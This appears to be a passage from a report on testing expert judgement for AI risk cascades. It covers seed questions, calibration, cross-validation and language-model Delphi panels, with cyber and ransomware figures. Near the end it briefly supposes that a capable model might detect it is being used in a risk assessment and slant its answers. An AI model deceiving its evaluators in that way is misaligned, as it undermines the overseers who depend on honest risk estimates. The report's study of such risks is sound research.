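Another objection, which Wilson and Farrow raised, is that a good performance may not last. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) investigated this in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* as the "random expert hypothesis", which holds that experts on a panel differ only because of chance disturbances during the exercise, so the top scorer was just lucky.

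The test compares real panels with scrambled ones. For each seed question, a computer randomly reassigns the answers among the experts, so each scrambled "expert" has a mixture of everyone's answers. The computer repeats this many times and records how much the scrambled experts differ. If real experts differed only by chance, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. Cooke and colleagues rejected that hypothesis on several measures, including the accuracy of the best expert and the spread between experts, at significance levels from one in a million to one in a trillion.

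The result makes it very unlikely that the differences are luck on individual questions, but it doesn't show whether they would last beyond the day. An expert who misunderstands what a 5% limit means will give bad ranges all afternoon. Scrambling would count this as a real difference, even though a short explanation might remove it. Testing the same experts again a few months later would help show whether the differences last.

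### From seed questions to cascades

Suppose the network engineer does best on 20 seed questions about past faults. The company then gives the engineer's estimate most of the weight when it calculates the probability that an outage caused by the new agent will disrupt hospital care. That weighting is justified only if people who judge past faults well also judge unprecedented cascades well.

Cross-validation shows only that skill on some seed questions predicts skill on other seed questions from the same study, which usually concern the same field. Colson and Cooke point out that true tests on the questions of interest are seldom possible, because people ask experts when they can't observe the answer. For cascades, the seed questions differ even more from the questions of interest. A seed question about last year's faults concerns one system in ordinary conditions, while the question of interest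 concerns several systems after two safeguards have failed.

Part of the skill may transfer. Knowing how to express uncertainty as a range is useful on any subject, and someone whose ranges are too narrow on familiar questions will probably be overconfident on unfamiliar ones too. Knowledge of the network transfers less well, because the engineer can't use it to work out how nurses cope without phones. Seed questions therefore seem more useful for identifying people whose estimates should be distrusted than for proving that anyone's should be trusted.

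The company could test whether the weights transfer between subjects by splitting the seed questions by subject. It could set the weights with twelve questions about the network, then check whether those weights improve predictions on eight questions about hospitals. Or it could set them with questions about the old agent and test them on trials of the new one. If the weights stopped helping when the subject changed, the company should not use them for the cascade.

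It could also choose seed questions that resemble the target. For example, it could find records of telephone failures at hospitals abroad and ask experts, "Given that the phones were down for more than a day, in how many of these 15 cases did the hospital cancel operations?" This at least tests whether experts can reason from a failure that has already happened. Critics expect them to understate the later links when they reason this way.

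Almost nobody has tried any of this for AI. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of studies connected with the Classical Model, has 31 entries under natural hazards, one under information security and no heading for AI.

### How experts have done on AI benchmarks

A few forecasts about AI, mostly of benchmark scores, can now be checked against results. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported that its median expert had underestimated progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the median forecast for the best score was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. Some of that gap could come from a difference in problem sets rather than faster progress, because the score depends on which set the testers use.

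Even several such misses would be weaker evidence of an expert's poor calibration than the same number of unrelated mistakes, because they may share a cause. If AI improves faster than experts expect, their estimates for programming, mathematics and science will all be too low.

The misses matter most for forecasts tied to a date. An expert's forecast that dangerous abilities will arrive in 2030 may be several years too late. The misses matter less for the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, who asked what attackers could do if an AI system could already perform a given task. Underestimating benchmark progress wouldn't make those estimates wrong, though it would make the dangerous cases seem further away.

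An expert who predicts benchmark scores accurately may still be wrong about harm. Suppose two experts both predict correctly that the telephone company's next agent will score 90% on a test of network management. One expects fewer outages because the agent will make fewer mistakes. The other expects more because the company will let the agent manage the whole country's network and send its night engineers home. The score wouldn't show which of them is right about outages, because they disagree about how people will use the agent. Workshop participants in the study by Jackson and colleagues similarly thought that, for risk models, benchmarks were useful for showing that an ability exists, but not how likely or how serious its use would be.

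Skilled general forecasters might do better than specialists, but the same participants did not settle whether these forecasters can estimate things such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters, has not yet covered such technical questions.

### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. According to Jackson and colleagues, people who understand both AI and the field at risk are especially rare. Panels are also hard to reassemble when the evidence changes, which may happen within weeks for AI.

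Lorenz and Fritz replace everyone in a Delphi exercise with language models. They give five copies of a model different profiles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and use another copy as the facilitator. Running the exercise on ten quantities from a cyber risk model took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers accept that nobody can check estimates of unobservable risks against the truth, so they look for tests that a reliable estimator should pass. The first test, for calibration, uses three cybersecurity benchmarks that publish the success rates of different AI agents. The researchers hid one result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the others.

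| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error, in percentage points | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The ranges cover GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. For GPT-5.1, the Brier score over all three benchmarks was 0.129, which is 0.006 for reliability, minus 0.040 for resolution, plus 0.163 for uncertainty. Miscalibration therefore added much less to the panel's score than telling strong agents from weak ones took off it. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results on Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked for its scores without supplying any of the others.

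These results are good, but the task was easier than estimating risk. The panel saw a ranked set of similar agents and had to place one more in the ranking. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Anyone forecasting the effects of a new AI system is in that position. The models' plausible ranges also contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test used a single round of estimates, so it does not show whether the Delphi discussion improves accuracy.

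To test how much the estimates depended on evidence, the researchers removed information, and the estimates got worse. When both the agents and the benchmark were anonymous, the estimates' correlation with the true values was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92. A negative correlation can arise because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess too low when the true value is high. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, and describing the benchmark barely helped. The models therefore relied heavily on what they already knew about the agents, and little is known about new agents.

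### Agreement with human experts

The remaining comparison was with human panels. In one study, two groups of people estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by an average of 5.0 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This shows that the models can give human-like answers. But nobody knows which group was right, and since GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the first group, it must have differed from the second by more than 11 points on average.

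Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware exercise that nine cybersecurity experts had done for Murray and colleagues. The models tracked the experts well on probabilities but not on counts. At the highest level of AI ability, the median answers were:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

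Multiplying the values in each column gives roughly 12,000 attempts for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Using Opus 4.1's estimates instead of GPT-5.1's would raise the estimated risk almost twentyfold, before accounting for how many attempts succeed.

Murray and colleagues had made their own comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Another model's quantities were far above the experts', so a simple correction won't work. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. This can't be right, because the more capable system in the question could do everything the weaker one could.

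The ransom question shows how most of a panel can make the same mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the average among victims who pay, but four of the five copies of each model started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. The human experts understood the question. In the Opus panel, the only copy that had read it correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower estimates. The corresponding copy in the GPT panel kept its estimate and explained the likely confusion. When the researchers reworded the question, every copy started close to $550,000.

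One advantage of such panels is that the researchers could find the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning, and fix it by running the exercise again. Few organisations could recall nine human experts to repeat an exercise. The researchers also repeated a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea level, adding observations made after the original experts had finished. GPT-5.1's central estimates fell by 11% to 28%, which shows that the panel responds to new evidence but doesn't show whether it responds by the right amount.

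### Why copies of one model are not independent experts

In the ransomware exercise, copies of one model gave similar answers. First answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 points when different models used the same profile. After the discussion, the difference between profiles had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The close agreement mostly reflects copies of one model moving towards each other, so the analyst shouldn't report it as a small margin of error.

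If every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation *r*, then *n* equally accurate experts are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of a model's copies had a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, five copies would be equivalent to 1.2 independent experts and a hundred copies to 1.25. Human experts who read the same papers also make related errors, but they at least have had different careers. An analyst using language models would learn more from a second model than from fifty more profiles on the same model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models and the spread of estimates before discussion as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

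Jackson and colleagues also worry that using a language model to estimate the risk from language models is circular, because any blind spot in the technology may affect both the system and its assessment. A more capable model might detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Policymakers may also distrust the results, even where they are as accurate as those of human experts. The workshop participants still wanted researchers to study the approach, because estimates from human experts are so scarce.

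A sensible compromise for the telephone company would be to run several different models on every link and use the results to find badly worded questions and large disagreements. Its human experts could then focus on the few links that matter most. The company could also give people and models the same seed questions.

### Which tests exist for AI cascades

| Test | What it checks | Data it needs | Done for AI cascades? |
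|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | Whether experts' ranges contain the truth as often as they should | Ten or more questions from the field with known answers | No known example |
| Brier or logarithmic score | Whether probabilities for yes-or-no events are accurate | Many resolved forecasts of events that aren't too rare | No, though researchers have scored predictions of benchmark results |
| Cross-validation of weights | Whether skill on some seed questions predicts skill on others | Several panels that have answered seed questions | No known example, but done for 49 studies in other fields |
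| Scrambling the panel | Whether differences between experts are luck | The same panels, with each expert's separate answers | No known example |
| Splitting seed questions by subject | Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar questions | Seed questions on at least two subjects | No known example |
| Removing or adding evidence | Whether estimates respond to relevant information | A panel that can repeat the exercise, which in practice means language models | No, though done for benchmark scores and sea level |
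| Comparison with a human panel | Whether language models give similar answers to people | Separate estimates and reasons from human experts | Only for single cyberattack scenarios, without effects on other sectors |
| Trials of one link | Whether the estimate for a single step is right | An experiment, such as novice hackers working with and without AI | For some steps in cyberattacks, but not for whole cascades |
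| Comparison with actual harm | Whether the final probability is right | Centuries of operation, or many independent operators | No |
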